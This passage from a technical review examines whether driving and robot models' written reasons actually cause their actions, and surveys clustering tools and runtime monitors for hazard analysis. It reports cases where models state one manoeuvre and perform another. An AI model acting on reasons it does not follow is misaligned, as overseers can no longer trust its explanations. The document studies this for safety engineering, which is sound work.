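Here d is the average distance between the new path and the path from the original text. Three ways of changing the text's meaning moved the path 0.48 to 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. That extra movement was 14% to 19% of the 3.28 metres caused by blanking the cameras.

| | Chembu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Manalu and colleagues |
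|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | One recorded street scene | Simulated roads, empty or with one obstacle | 349 recorded events in the model's usual format |
| Inserted text | Five reasons written for the scene | Reasons to brake or accelerate | Edited versions of the model's own reasons |
| Control | None described | Own text put back | Own text put back, and paraphrases |
| Measure | Whether plotted paths visibly spread | Average shift in metres, and distance driven | Average shift in metres beyond a paraphrase |
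| Effect on Alpamayo 1.5 | None | Strong | Moderate |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from measurement. At the simulator's top speed of 8.5 metres per second, a two-second path is 17 metres long, and a shift of 0.39 metres is about 2% of that. A shift that small would be easy to miss on a plot, but it is clear in averages over 266 pairs of predictions. The choice of scene also matters. A green light and a car that is already accelerating both favour driving on, and an average over 349 events can include many in which the text changes nothing.

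By contrast, the simulated images probably inflate the text's effect. Alpamayo learned from real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that unfamiliar images probably weaken its vision, so it relies more on the text. They therefore call their effects upper bounds, which is consistent with the smaller effect on real footage.

None of this explains why the text had no effect even with the images and the motion record both hidden. If those inputs had merely outweighed the text, hiding them should have revealed its influence, as it did for OpenREAD. Alpamayo's path decoder reads internal activity that the language model stores while processing the words, so swapping the words changes nothing unless someone also recomputes that activity. Nguyen and colleagues describe recomputing it. Chembu and colleagues don't describe checking that the new text reached the decoder, and the most likely explanation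 of their null result is that the text never reached it.

One of their other findings does hold up. When they removed all the reasoning but kept the other inputs, Alpamayo 1.5's path barely changed. Manalu and colleagues also found that deleting the text moved the path only 0.005 metres more than paraphrasing it did. So the model can drive without a written reason, though a wrong one can send it off course.

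The KAIST study also confirmed the result for ORION, which reacted no more to an instruction to do the opposite than to a paraphrase. AutoVLA, a fourth model, reacted more to having its text removed than to most changes in the text's meaning. In the simulator, inserted reasons had only a third to a fifth as much effect on Alpamayo R1 as on Alpamayo 1.5, which went through extra reinforcement learning to make its reasons and actions match. A result for one version therefore can't be carried over to the next, and engineers who use Alpamayo 2 Super would have to repeat the tests.

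### Checking reasons against the scene and the path

A written reason can influence the planned path and still misdescribe the scene. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports a manual check of 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers counted a reason as reliable if the scene supported it, the proposed manoeuvre was safe and the manoeuvre followed sensibly from the reason. Fifty reasons failed. In 43 of these, the scene did not support the reason, as when the text described a vehicle in the next lane as being ahead. Reasons for following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but reasons for changing lane were reliable in only 16 of 42. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving.

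Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that didn't match the reason. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, and Yu and colleagues built a runtime monitor based on mismatches.

Manalu and colleagues report a worse match. When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, while AutoVLA's did so in 187 of 202. But they judged direction by where the path ended relative to the car's starting position. A car that nudges left on a road that bends right will end up on the right, and they would count this as a contradiction. The figure of 71 therefore probably understates how often Alpamayo 1.5 does what it writes, particularly as many of its sideways moves are slight. Yu and colleagues recognised the problem and had their monitor compare each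 path with the lane.

The KAIST team also edited real images to remove the object each model had named as its reason, along with the object's shadows and reflections, then ran the model again. The new explanations never described the missing object as present, which is good evidence that the stated reasons depend on the scene. But the new path did not always match the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while its path stayed roughly the same.

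Disturbing the sensors gives weaker evidence. Yu and colleagues report that Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo-R1 and found that its path moved 5.3 times further when its written reasoning also changed. This doesn't show that the reasoning drove the path, because a severe disturbance could change both independently, just as one image can produce both ORION's text and its path. To tell which happened, someone would have to hold the text fixed while disturbing the image.

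Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose the action. An annotator compared 200 outputs of the driving model Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned better paths even where its reasons had not improved or had worsened, so better driving is not evidence of better reasons.

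They then trained a model of their own to be more consistent. Its output has a scene description, a justification, a named manoeuvre and a path, and a trace τ passes only if five pairs all agree:

F(τ) = R(scene, description) × R(description, justification) × R(justification, manoeuvre) × R(manoeuvre, path) × R(justification, path)

Each R is 1 if the pair agrees and 0 if it doesn't. With training for accurate paths alone, 43.4% of outputs were fully consistent. Training with a critic that estimates these values raised the share to 61.4%, but the average path error grew slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Google's Gemini model supplied the critic's training labels and scored the final outputs, so part of the gain may come from learning how Gemini tends to score outputs.

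Foutter and colleagues say that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model can write a flawless chain of reasons yet compute the path without using them. Their stricter definition requires that changing the stated reasons change what the car does. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the image shows.

They also painted hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles into 66 street scenes. The consistent model responded properly in both its text and its path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, though the paper presents it as a 1.6-fold improvement. The individual failures are more informative. When a cyclist was painted into the scene, a model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote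 that it would yield, but steered without slowing.

### Switching features inside robot policies on and off

Tests on internal features follow the same logic but bypass the text. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, looked for features connected with moments such as a grasp or a release. They located these moments from the movement of the robot's hand, then picked out sparse-autoencoder features whose activity jumped or switched at the same time. To test a feature, they multiplied its activity by a factor, with zero switching it off, and passed only the difference back into the network:

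h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z)

Here h is the original internal activity, z and z′ are the features before and after the change, and D is the autoencoder's decoder.

Results depended on the model. In OpenVLA, an open robot-arm policy, switching off single features made the robot fail more tasks. In π0.5, doing this in the part that handles images and language made hardly any difference. In the part that generates movement, changing highly ranked features made performance collapse under nearly every method of ranking them. If a robot stops working whichever highly ranked features someone changes, its failure doesn't confirm that one of them meant "release the object".

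The formula adds back only the difference because an autoencoder's copy of the network's activity can closely match the original and still be useless for controlling the robot. At one layer of OpenVLA, the copy captured 99.9% of the variation, yet when Jin and colleagues ran the robot on the copy alone, its success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each movement from a fixed set of steps, so a tiny error can make it choose the wrong step, and the errors accumulate. π0.5, which produces continuous movements, still succeeded on at least 95% of its tasks in the same test. Engineers should therefore judge an autoencoder by how the robot behaves with it, since the reconstruction score doesn't predict such a failure.

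In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a policy's internal activity during one task, then used it to replace the policy's activity, step by step, while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. The robot should look for the cup in the new scene if the policy represents the task as "pick up the cup", but repeat the old path if the policy has stored a movement towards certain coordinates. With π0.5, the robot followed the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The rate was 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, so the π0.5 result does not hold for all policies.

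Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real arm, with the object moved 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during recording. In all 50 runs the arm went to the recorded position, where it picked up the wrong block if there was one and otherwise closed on air. This is a strong causal effect, but it doesn't show that the policy ignores the object when nobody interferes. The main simulated tests overwrote layers close to the output of π0.5, where activity has probably already become a specific movement, so overwriting it at every step is rather like replaying recorded commands. Grant and colleagues cite separate evidence that the policy may often ignore the object even without interference. On a benchmark that shifts objects slightly, the success rate of π0.5 is at most 38%, compared with above 85% on the standard tasks.

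Researchers disagree about whether the features in robot policies are mostly general, such as "closing the gripper", or mostly memorised pieces of particular demonstrations. Swann and colleagues sort features into these two groups with a classifier trained on statistics about when each feature is active. They have also used features of π0.5 to steer a real robot towards particular objects when it was given no instruction. Jin and colleagues object that a feature appearing alongside an event in a video doesn't establish that the feature causes anything.

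Grant and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty, which is that each object usually sits in the same place during training. A feature for "basket" and a feature for "the spot where the basket was" are therefore active at the same times, and steering either one produces the same movement. Researchers can tell the two apart only by moving the basket. Until someone does this for a large sample of features, any estimate of the share of features that are general rests on an untested assumption. The distinction matters for hazard analysis because a general feature might help engineers foresee problems in new situations, while a memorised one describes only the old situations.

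### Readable copies of a braking policy

Surrogates are hard to check on an opaque controller because nobody knows the correct explanation. In *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by starting from a hand-written braking policy. Its rules combine the distance to the vehicle ahead, the time to collision, the closing speed and the local traffic density. The researchers trained a set of 350 decision trees to imitate this policy from 14 named inputs, then ran each policy in two simulated towns. They fitted a further set of 400 trees to the resulting braking and applied SHAP to those trees.

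SHAP ranked distance, closing speed and time to collision highest, and gave little weight to the car's position in its lane. This agrees with the written rules, so the method recovered the main causes where the answer was known. But the case was easy, because the inputs already had meaningful names and an analyst could have read the rules directly. The test doesn't show that a surrogate would find the causes in a network that drives from camera images.

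The fit of the surrogates looks excellent, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.96 and 0.99 on held-out data. But the car was hardly ever braking. In Town05 the imitating policy braked in 4% of recorded moments, and the surrogate's typical error over all moments was 0.046 on a scale where 1 is full braking. If the errors all fell in the braking moments, the typical error there would be

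0.046 / √0.04 = 0.23

This is about a third of the average braking force of 0.67. The true figure may be much lower, but the overall fit can't rule out one this large. Wang and colleagues repeated the SHAP analysis for braking moments alone, which guards against a ranking that describes only uneventful driving. The random split between training and test data may also make the fit look better than it is, because neighbouring moments from one drive can end up in both sets and the previous brake command is one of the inputs.

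In Town10HD, the explanation of the imitating policy closely resembled that of the original, but Wang and colleagues found that much of the resemblance came from a safety fallback. In risky conditions, hand-written rules computed a second brake command, and the car applied whichever command was stronger. The fallback's activation rate was 79% in Town10HD and under 0.1% in Town05. An engineer who explained only the car's overall braking could have credited the learned policy with caution that came from the rules. That error would matter as soon as someone relaxed the fallback to make the ride smoother.

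### What an unfaithful explanation does to a hazard log

A hazard log lists the causes of each hazard and the countermeasure for each cause. Of the 150 reasons that Yu and colleagues checked, only 74 fitted both the scene and the planned path. Even some of those 74 would not belong in the log as causes, because ORION's text often fits its path without influencing it.

An explanation with the wrong cause wastes effort and can end the search for the right one. Suppose a car sometimes brakes hard on an open road because of a shadow, but its text explanation gives the cause as a pedestrian at the kerb. The team might retrain the controller on more scenes with pedestrians and find that the explanations no longer include them. It may then close the hazard log entry, even though the car still brakes for shadows and endangers the traffic behind it.

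The model's text can also leave out real causes. No analyst reading ORION's text would list the word "depicts" as a triggering condition, although repeating it shortened the path more than the braking passage did. If a robot arm's explanation is "reaching for the block", an analyst would consider what happens when the camera fails to recognise the block. But if the policy is actually heading for where the block used to be, the worse hazard is a person's hand there. Better block recognition would not prevent that injury, but a sensor that stops the gripper when something unexpected is in its way might.

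A reason that does influence the action needs its own entry in the hazard analysis. For Alpamayo 1.5, one possible cause of a collision is that the text describes a clear road while a pedestrian stands at the kerb. A suitable countermeasure is a braking system that takes no input from the text. Nguyen and colleagues see a trade-off, because the close connection between reasons and actions makes the reasons informative but also lets errors in them affect the steering and brakes.

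Engineers can still use explanations they don't trust if they mark each resulting cause in the log as a conjecture and record the test that would support it. For the car that brakes on an open road, the test is to replay the scene without the pedestrian. If the car still brakes, the engineers need to replace the cause in the entry or add a second one.

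## Using explanations to find dangerous conditions during testing

During testing, engineers usually start with hundreds or thousands of wrong outputs and no explanation for any of them. To use these failures in a hazard analysis, they have to work out what the failing inputs have in common. A single misread photograph is of little use in a hazard log. But if the misread photographs show drivers with their heads turned more than 50 degrees, engineers can record that as a triggering condition, estimate how often it occurs, and look for a countermeasure.

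Researchers at the University of Luxembourg have built three tools for this task with IEE, which makes car sensors. Most of their test cases are networks that monitor people inside a car. One network sorts a driver's gaze into eight directions. It classified about 96% of 132,630 test images correctly but failed on 5,371. An engineer skimming that many images could easily miss a rare but potentially dangerous condition.

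### HUDD: grouping failures by internal relevance

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, introduced HUDD, which works only on images the network got wrong. For each image, it starts from the network's output and passes a relevance score backwards, layer by layer. Each neuron's score goes to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a score of 0.6 and two others contributed to it in the ratio 2:1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. This gives a heatmap H for every internal layer, and the distance between images a and b at one layer is

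d(a, b) = √Σ(Hₐ − H_b)²

where the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer.

A clustering program treats every image as its own group, then repeatedly merges similar groups. It chooses the number of groups beyond which more splitting would barely make the groups more uniform. HUDD does this for each layer and keeps the layer with the most uniform groups. An engineer then looks at about five images from each group and names what they share. For the gaze network, HUDD produced 16 groups, so the engineer would look at 80 images instead of 5,371.

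In some of the gaze groups, the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. One group contained eyes looking straight ahead, which none of the eight labels covered. More training images would not correct that failure, because the fault is in the specification. Another network classified the position of the driver's head, and two of its groups consisted of faces with visible teeth, which were absent from the training images. The researchers had not listed teeth among the likely causes, so clustering can suggest triggering conditions that nobody had thought of. But they did not edit out the teeth and run the network again, so this cause is still a conjecture.

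Fahmy and colleagues scored the groups using simulator images, for which they knew settings such as head angle and gaze angle. They listed values of these settings that were likely to cause trouble, such as the boundaries between gaze directions. A group counted as explanatory if one of these settings varied at least 50% less within the group than across all failures and its average in the group was close to a listed value. Between 57% and 88% of groups met both criteria, depending on the network.

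This test is lenient. The gaze boundaries are 45 degrees apart, and an average within 11.25 degrees of a boundary counts as close, so half of all possible averages qualify. A group of similar-looking eyes could often pass by chance. Running the same test on groups of correctly classified images would have shown how often this happens, but the researchers did not do so.

For retraining, HUDD also selects the new images closest to the failure groups. Across six networks, retraining raised accuracy by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points, but most of the larger gains came from having more images. When the researchers labelled the same number of randomly chosen images, the better of two simple retraining methods came within 0.30 to 2.08 points of HUDD.

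### SAFE: grouping failures without opening the network

Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, replaced the heatmaps with a description of the images themselves. Their tool, SAFE, passes each failing image through VGG-16, a separate network already trained to recognise everyday objects. VGG-16 turns the image into 512 numbers that describe features such as shapes and edges. SAFE condenses these to 256 and groups images whose numbers are similar, leaving out isolated images as noise. SAFE never examines the inside of the network under test, so engineers can use it even when the supplier keeps the internals secret.

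The following table compares the tools on the three networks for which the researchers could list likely causes. The SAFE figures are medians over ten trained copies of each network, except for accuracy, which comes from ten rounds of retraining.

| Measure | Tool | Gaze | Drowsiness | Head position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | SAFE | 25 | 26 | 24 |
| | HUDD | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| Groups that match a likely cause | SAFE | 86% | 100% | 90% |
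| | HUDD | 86% | 57% | 88% |
| Likely causes covered by a group | SAFE | 92% | 64% | 80% |
| | HUDD | 71% | 50% | 60% |
| Accuracy after retraining | SAFE | 96.74% | 96.29% | 69.58% |
| | HUDD | 96.23% | 94.41% | 68.13% |

SAFE also needed much less time and storage than HUDD. For the gaze network, SAFE extracted its features in about three minutes and stored them in 74 megabytes, while HUDD needed over an hour and 79 gigabytes for its heatmaps.

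On these figures, a tool with no access to the network's internal workings did at least as well as one that examines them. This suggests that the benefit comes from sorting and describing the failures, and that examining the network's internal workings adds little. But the tools differ in more than the features they use. SAFE also uses a different clustering method, and it produced more groups for all three networks. Smaller groups tend to be more uniform, and having more of them makes it more likely that each cause on the list is covered.

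The scoring also rewards visual resemblance, which SAFE sorts by. The drowsiness network only has to decide whether an eye is open or closed. In one run that Attaoui and colleagues report in detail, SAFE covered three more of the likely causes than HUDD did for this network, but two of those three were gaze angles, which probably have little to do with whether an eye is closed. Both tools covered all the causes that concern the eyelids.

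A later study by much the same team, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023), removes the first weakness. The team compared 99 combinations of features and clustering methods, so heatmaps and image features could be paired with the same clustering methods. They also created failures with known causes by taking images that a network had classified correctly and adding something that made it fail, such as a face mask, sunglasses, blur or darkness.

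The best combination used image features from a separate pre-trained network. In the best-performing combinations, an average of 94.3% of the images in a group shared a cause of failure, and the groups covered 96.7% of the causes. These combinations remained reliable when some causes accounted for less than 10% of the failures.

This is good evidence that engineers can find visible triggering conditions without examining the network's internals. It is weaker evidence that examining them wouldn't help, because every cause the researchers introduced changed how the image looked. The same misleading cue might also make a network fail on images that look quite different, and heatmaps might group those failures better. None of the three studies tests such a case directly.

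### SEDE: from a group of failures to a rule

With both HUDD and SAFE, an engineer still has to notice what the images share. If a network fails only when the head is turned and the light comes from one side, the engineer might notice the head and overlook the light. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, introduced SEDE to produce the description automatically. It starts with groups of failing real photographs from HUDD, then runs three searches in a simulator for each group:

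- The first finds varied simulated images whose heatmaps fall within the group.
- The second finds images close to these on which the network fails.
- The third finds, for each failing image, a very similar one on which the network succeeds.

Each evolutionary search changes and recombines simulator settings and keeps the images that best meet its goal. A rule-learning program then looks for settings that separate the failures from the successes, using the near-identical pairs to help locate the boundary.

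Fahmy and colleagues give an example for the head-position network in which the program produces five rules, applied in order. Together they simplify to this condition for failure:

sideways turn > 50.34°, or (sideways turn ≥ 13.34° and tilt > 60°)

SEDE then adds "looking up by more than 10°" to the rule, because all the failing images in the group share this feature. The similar images on which the network succeeds also show people looking up, so this part of the rule does not separate failures from successes. An engineer who limited the hazard to drivers looking up might miss the same failure in drivers whose heads are turned but level. Testing the network on a few simulated images of such drivers would show whether it fails on them too.

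The first part of the rule can go into the hazard log as a triggering condition: the driver's head is turned so far that one eye is barely visible. The harm is that the car misjudges where the driver is looking and gives no warning when the driver stops watching the road. To estimate the risk, engineers need to know how often the condition occurs and how often the network then fails. For one of SEDE's rules, the network was right on only 10.2% of matching images, compared with 87.0% of random simulated images. If drivers met such a condition 1% of the time (an invented figure), it would add

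0.01 × (1 − 0.102) ≈ 0.009

or about nine wrong outputs in every 1,000 images.

Engineers could retrain the network on more images of turned heads, or add a second camera on the other side of the dashboard to keep both eyes in view. After either change, they can generate new images that match the rule and measure whether the failures have become rarer.

SEDE produced rules for 26 of 31 groups. For 25 of them, the network was significantly less accurate on simulated images that matched the rule than on random ones. The difference varied widely, and the smallest significant one was between 87.0% accuracy on random images and 79.8% on matching ones. The simulator also limits which causes SEDE can describe. In one of the groups without a rule, the cause may have been jewellery, which the simulator can't draw.

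### What the retraining gains show

SEDE also uses its rules to generate images for retraining. The table shows accuracy on real photographs, averaged over ten repetitions. One head-position network used a simple face simulator and the other a more detailed one.

| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD's selection | SEDE's images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks | 80.06% | 77.41% | 79.94% | 86.14% |
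| Head position, simple simulator | 51.65% | 44.33% | 45.80% | 56.15% |
| Head position, detailed simulator | 51.03% | 55.57% | 60.65% | 69.68% |

The largest gain is 18.65 percentage points, about nine more than with HUDD's selection. In two of the three cases, the other methods made the network worse. SEDE's rules came from simulated images, so better results on real photographs are a sign that the rules describe something that also matters outside the simulator.

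The accuracy gains would probably be smaller for new drivers. The researchers used the same test photographs to find the failure groups, pick the best of three retrained networks and measure the final accuracy. All 500 test photographs for the head-position networks showed the same person. The results for the other methods also came from the best of three networks, so the comparison between methods is fairer than the gains themselves. Even after the largest gain, the network was wrong on about 30% of the photographs.

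It is also unclear how much the readable rules contributed. The searches had already produced many failing images before SEDE learned any rules, and Fahmy and colleagues did not try retraining on those images alone. The accuracy gain did not require an engineer to read or understand a rule. The result supports targeted training data as a countermeasure, but it doesn't show that explanations help engineers choose countermeasures.

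### Decision trees and robots that work beside people

When every test run is simulated, engineers know the settings and can fit rules to them without heatmaps. Fahmy and colleagues describe earlier work by Abdessalem and colleagues that fits such rules during the search for dangerous conditions. A decision tree learns which settings tend to produce dangerous outcomes, and the next round of tests concentrates on those settings. Engineers receive the relevant branches of the tree at the end.

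The same method suits a collaborative robot, which works beside people without a fence. Suppose a robot arm hands parts to a worker, and engineers simulate 1,000 handovers with different arm speeds, hand speeds and reaching angles (the figures are invented). The arm hits the worker's hand in 40 runs. One branch of the tree contains 36 of these collisions in only 60 runs, all with the hand moving faster than 1.5 metres per second and the arm faster than 0.5. The collision rate is 60% in that branch and about 0.4% elsewhere.

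The tree gives the engineers a triggering condition and a candidate countermeasure, which is to keep the arm below 0.5 metres per second whenever a hand is within reach. They can test this limit by repeating the runs with it in place. The tree describes the arm, its controller and the worker together, so it works even if the controller is completely opaque. But if every simulated worker wears the same gloves, the tree can't show whether gloves affect the danger.

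### Searching for hazards without an explanation

A simulated worker who follows the normal procedure will rarely trigger a failure. Engineers can instead let a search program choose the worker's actions and reward it for bringing the worker's hand closer to the moving arm. With eight possible actions at each of six steps, there are 8⁶ = 262,144 sequences, too many to try one by one in a slow simulator, so the program mostly tries variations of the most dangerous sequences it has found. It might find that the arm hits a worker who reaches in, pulls back and reaches in again just as the arm restarts.

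Engineers can search a simulator for collisions without an explanation of the controller, and they can replay any collision they find. Such a collision is stronger evidence of a hazard than a suspicious heatmap if the simulator is realistic and a real person might behave as the simulated person did. But one collision doesn't show the full range of dangerous conditions. The engineers still have to vary the timing and speed, and a decision tree can then summarise the results.

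Existing tools differ in how much of this work they leave to the engineer. DeepJanus, which Fahmy and colleagues discuss, searches for pairs of nearly identical inputs, one of which makes the network fail, and leaves the engineer to interpret them. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) presents ORBIT, which uses simulators that can't supply the correct answers to search for varied, realistic images likely to make a network fail. For safety analysis, the paper recommends clustering the images afterwards. Search finds more failures, and explanations such as clusters or rules turn them into conditions that an engineer can enter in a hazard log.

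### Newer tools and the failures they miss

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) takes safety-relevant categories from the operational design domain and looks for those in which a network performs badly. Engineers can act on the result directly, for example by collecting more images in the weak category. But someone must name the categories first, and would probably not have listed visible teeth. Clustering can find an unexpected category like that, but the engineer then has to interpret the group.

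*CAFD* (2026) uses clusters to evaluate methods of testing networks. It adopts a procedure by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who group failing images by their VGG-16 features and treat each group as a separate fault. Like SAFE, this procedure does not examine the network under test. If it groups together images that look alike but fail for two different reasons, a testing method gets no credit for finding the second cause.

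All these clustering tools need failures that have already happened, usually several of each kind. For the head-position network, SAFE required about nine similar failures to form a group. The test set had 2,825 images, so a condition present in one image in 1,000 would appear in about three. Even if the network failed on each of these images, SAFE would probably discard them as noise. More test images would help only if they included the condition.

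These networks also differ from a complete robot. Most classify single images, and engineers can check each answer against a correct label. One network in the 2023 comparison predicts steering angles, but the researchers tested it on recorded images, not in a moving car. A small steering error may be harmless on a straight road but fatal on a narrow bridge. Attaoui and colleagues leave tests of the whole system to future work.

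Only one of the Luxembourg studies tested people. For SAFE, the researchers showed 19 doctoral students sets of five, ten and 15 images and asked them to choose the shared feature from a list. Seventeen chose correctly with five images, 16 with ten and 14 with 15. The differences could easily be due to chance, but the result supports the assumption that five images per group are enough. The study does not show that the groups help engineers find more hazards, because no students worked without the groups and the list already contained the likely causes. The researchers say a larger study would be difficult because few people have training in both safety analysis and neural networks.

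## Using explanations to warn of failures during operation

Even thorough testing will leave some dangerous conditions undiscovered when a robot enters service. A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches the controller in operation and warns or intervenes when failure looks likely. Engineers can build one from an explanation method by recording explanations while the robot is working normally and reducing each one to a number. The monitor then raises an alarm when the number moves too far from its usual range. Used this way, the monitor is a countermeasure that works without anyone reading the explanations. Using an explanation is worthwhile if it makes the warning earlier or more accurate, or if it helps someone find out what is going wrong.

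### Turning a heatmap into an alarm

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) is an early monitor of this kind for DAVE-2, a small NVIDIA network that turns a camera image into a steering angle. For each image, ThirdEye makes 20 noisy copies, computes a gradient heatmap for each copy and averages the heatmaps, because single ones fluctuate. In the version described here, it then scores how much the averaged heatmap has changed since the previous frame, on the assumption that rapid changes signal uncertainty. It keeps only the highest score in each short window of frames. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to the scores from normal driving in sunny weather and set the threshold at the level that only 5% of normal windows should exceed.

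Tests of ThirdEye covered 349 simulated failures in which the car left the road. About a third happened in darkness or bad weather that was absent from the network's training data. The rest happened in sunshine, with networks that had deliberate faults such as wrongly labelled training data. ThirdEye predicted 98% of the failures three seconds ahead, but only 44% of its alarms were correct. Earlier work in the same simulator had found that three seconds was enough time to avoid a failure at 30 mph.

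The researchers compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle, a monitor that checks whether the camera images look unusual and does not examine the driving network. SelfOracle predicted 75% of failures three seconds ahead. With the faulty networks, it predicted only 54%, compared with ThirdEye's 100%, probably because the images look normal until the car is about to leave the road. The heatmaps improved the warning in this comparison, but they did not help anyone understand it, because the alarm is a single number that does not indicate a cause.

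### Better warnings without an explanation

Two of ThirdEye's developers later tested it against a method that produces no explanation. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, trained many copies of DAVE-2 on the same data from different random starting parameters. The copies in such an ensemble tend to agree on familiar roads and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The variance of their N steering angles therefore serves as a measure of uncertainty:

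u = (1/N) Σ (yₙ − ȳ)²

Here yₙ is the angle from copy n and ȳ is the average of these angles. If three copies output 2, 3 and 4 degrees, u is about 0.7. If they output −10, 3 and 16 degrees, the average is still 3 but u is about 113.

The following table gives averages over three sets of simulated failures, for warnings one to three seconds before a failure. Precision (P) is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall (R) is the share of failures that the monitor detected. The combined score, 10PR/(9P + R), gives more weight to recall because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm.

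| Monitor | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 copies | 96% | 94% | 94 |
| Ensemble of 5 copies | 78% | 94% | 90 |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66 |

When predicting failures three seconds ahead, the larger ensemble caught 84% of them and ThirdEye caught 82%. The ensemble gave far fewer false alarms, with 89% of its warnings correct compared with 24% of ThirdEye's. ThirdEye was also 105 times slower than the ensembles. The fastest ensemble needed 2.5 milliseconds per image, so ThirdEye needed at least about a quarter of a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels 3.5 metres.

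The comparison is not entirely even. Grewal and colleagues changed how they calculated the time windows, which altered the scores of both older monitors, and they reported each monitor at its best threshold. The recorded drives came from earlier studies, so the ensembles apparently scored images from cars that other networks were steering. If so, the ensembles were detecting unfamiliar situations without access to the controller that failed. ThirdEye did have access, which makes the result worse for it.

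All of this concerns one lane-keeping network in one simulator. A copy of DAVE-2 takes up about five megabytes, so running 50 is easy. Running even five copies of a driving model with ten billion parameters would take a lot of memory and computation, which is a good reason to look for warning signs inside a single model.

### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

Tests of monitors contain far more failures than ordinary operation does. Suppose that a robot fails in one of every 10,000 one-second windows, and that its monitor detects 98% of failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of normal windows. Over 10,000 windows, the expected numbers are:

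true alarms = 0.98 × 1 = 0.98

false alarms = 0.05 × 9,999 ≈ 500

That is about 510 false alarms for each true one. The 10,000 windows last less than three hours, so a false alarm would sound every 20 seconds and a safety driver would soon ignore the alarms. Getting one false alarm per true one would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000. Real crashes are much rarer. At the 1.28 crashes per million miles that TechSpot reported for Waymo, a car travelling at 30 mph would crash about once in 94 million seconds.

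How much a false alarm matters depends on how the robot responds. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift* (Ghaleb, Allahloh and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that uses uncertainty alone to estimate a simulated robot arm's risk of failure. When the estimated risk is high, the arm pauses to look again or a conventional motion planner takes over. The monitor raised the success rate from 57.5% to 77.2% under disturbances such as changed lighting and hidden objects. A more sensitive monitor raised it further, but intervened 21.6 times per run instead of 11.5. Some unwanted contacts also happened during pauses or while the planner was in control, so engineers have to include the interventions in the hazard analysis.

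### Naming the features behind an alarm

When a robot's gripper closes short of a bowl, someone watching can't tell whether the policy located the bowl incorrectly or triggered the grip too early. The difference matters to an engineer because the two faults probably need different fixes. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a monitor that is meant to distinguish such faults by showing the internal features behind each alarm.

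MIND takes its features from a sparse autoencoder. Ahmed and colleagues name them from a list fixed in advance, with entries such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", rather than from examples. A feature gets a name only if the named fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and the feature is active at least 5% of the time when the fact is true. The researchers keep the name only if it passes the same test on new runs.

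The 90% requirement makes an active feature good evidence for the fact, but the 5% requirement is so low that an inactive feature may be little evidence against it. A "bowl grasped" feature could pass the test while staying inactive through most successful grasps. MIND's diagnoses often rely on inactive features, so they are sound only if the features that share a name together cover most cases where the fact is true.

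The researchers also tested whether the policy acts through the features that represent decisions. They clamped a feature, holding its activity at 1.5 times its recorded maximum while the robot ran. In OpenVLA this worked for 12 of 14 movements. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while clamping other features or random directions barely changed it.

In π0.5 the effect was reversed. Clamping the feature for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues found that directions fitted with labelled data also pointed the wrong way, and they attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. The feature's name may still describe when the feature is active, but an engineer who used the name to predict the effect of changing the feature would expect the opposite of what happens. The researchers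 did not clamp features for states such as "bowl grasped", so the only evidence for those names is that they match the recordings.

To detect failures, MIND tracks whether each named feature is active, how much of the time it has been active over three recent periods, and how often it switches on and off. Unlike ThirdEye, it learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. In its basic form it adds up these measurements z with learned weights w, so the difference between the current score s and the average score s̄ of successful runs splits exactly into parts:

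s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

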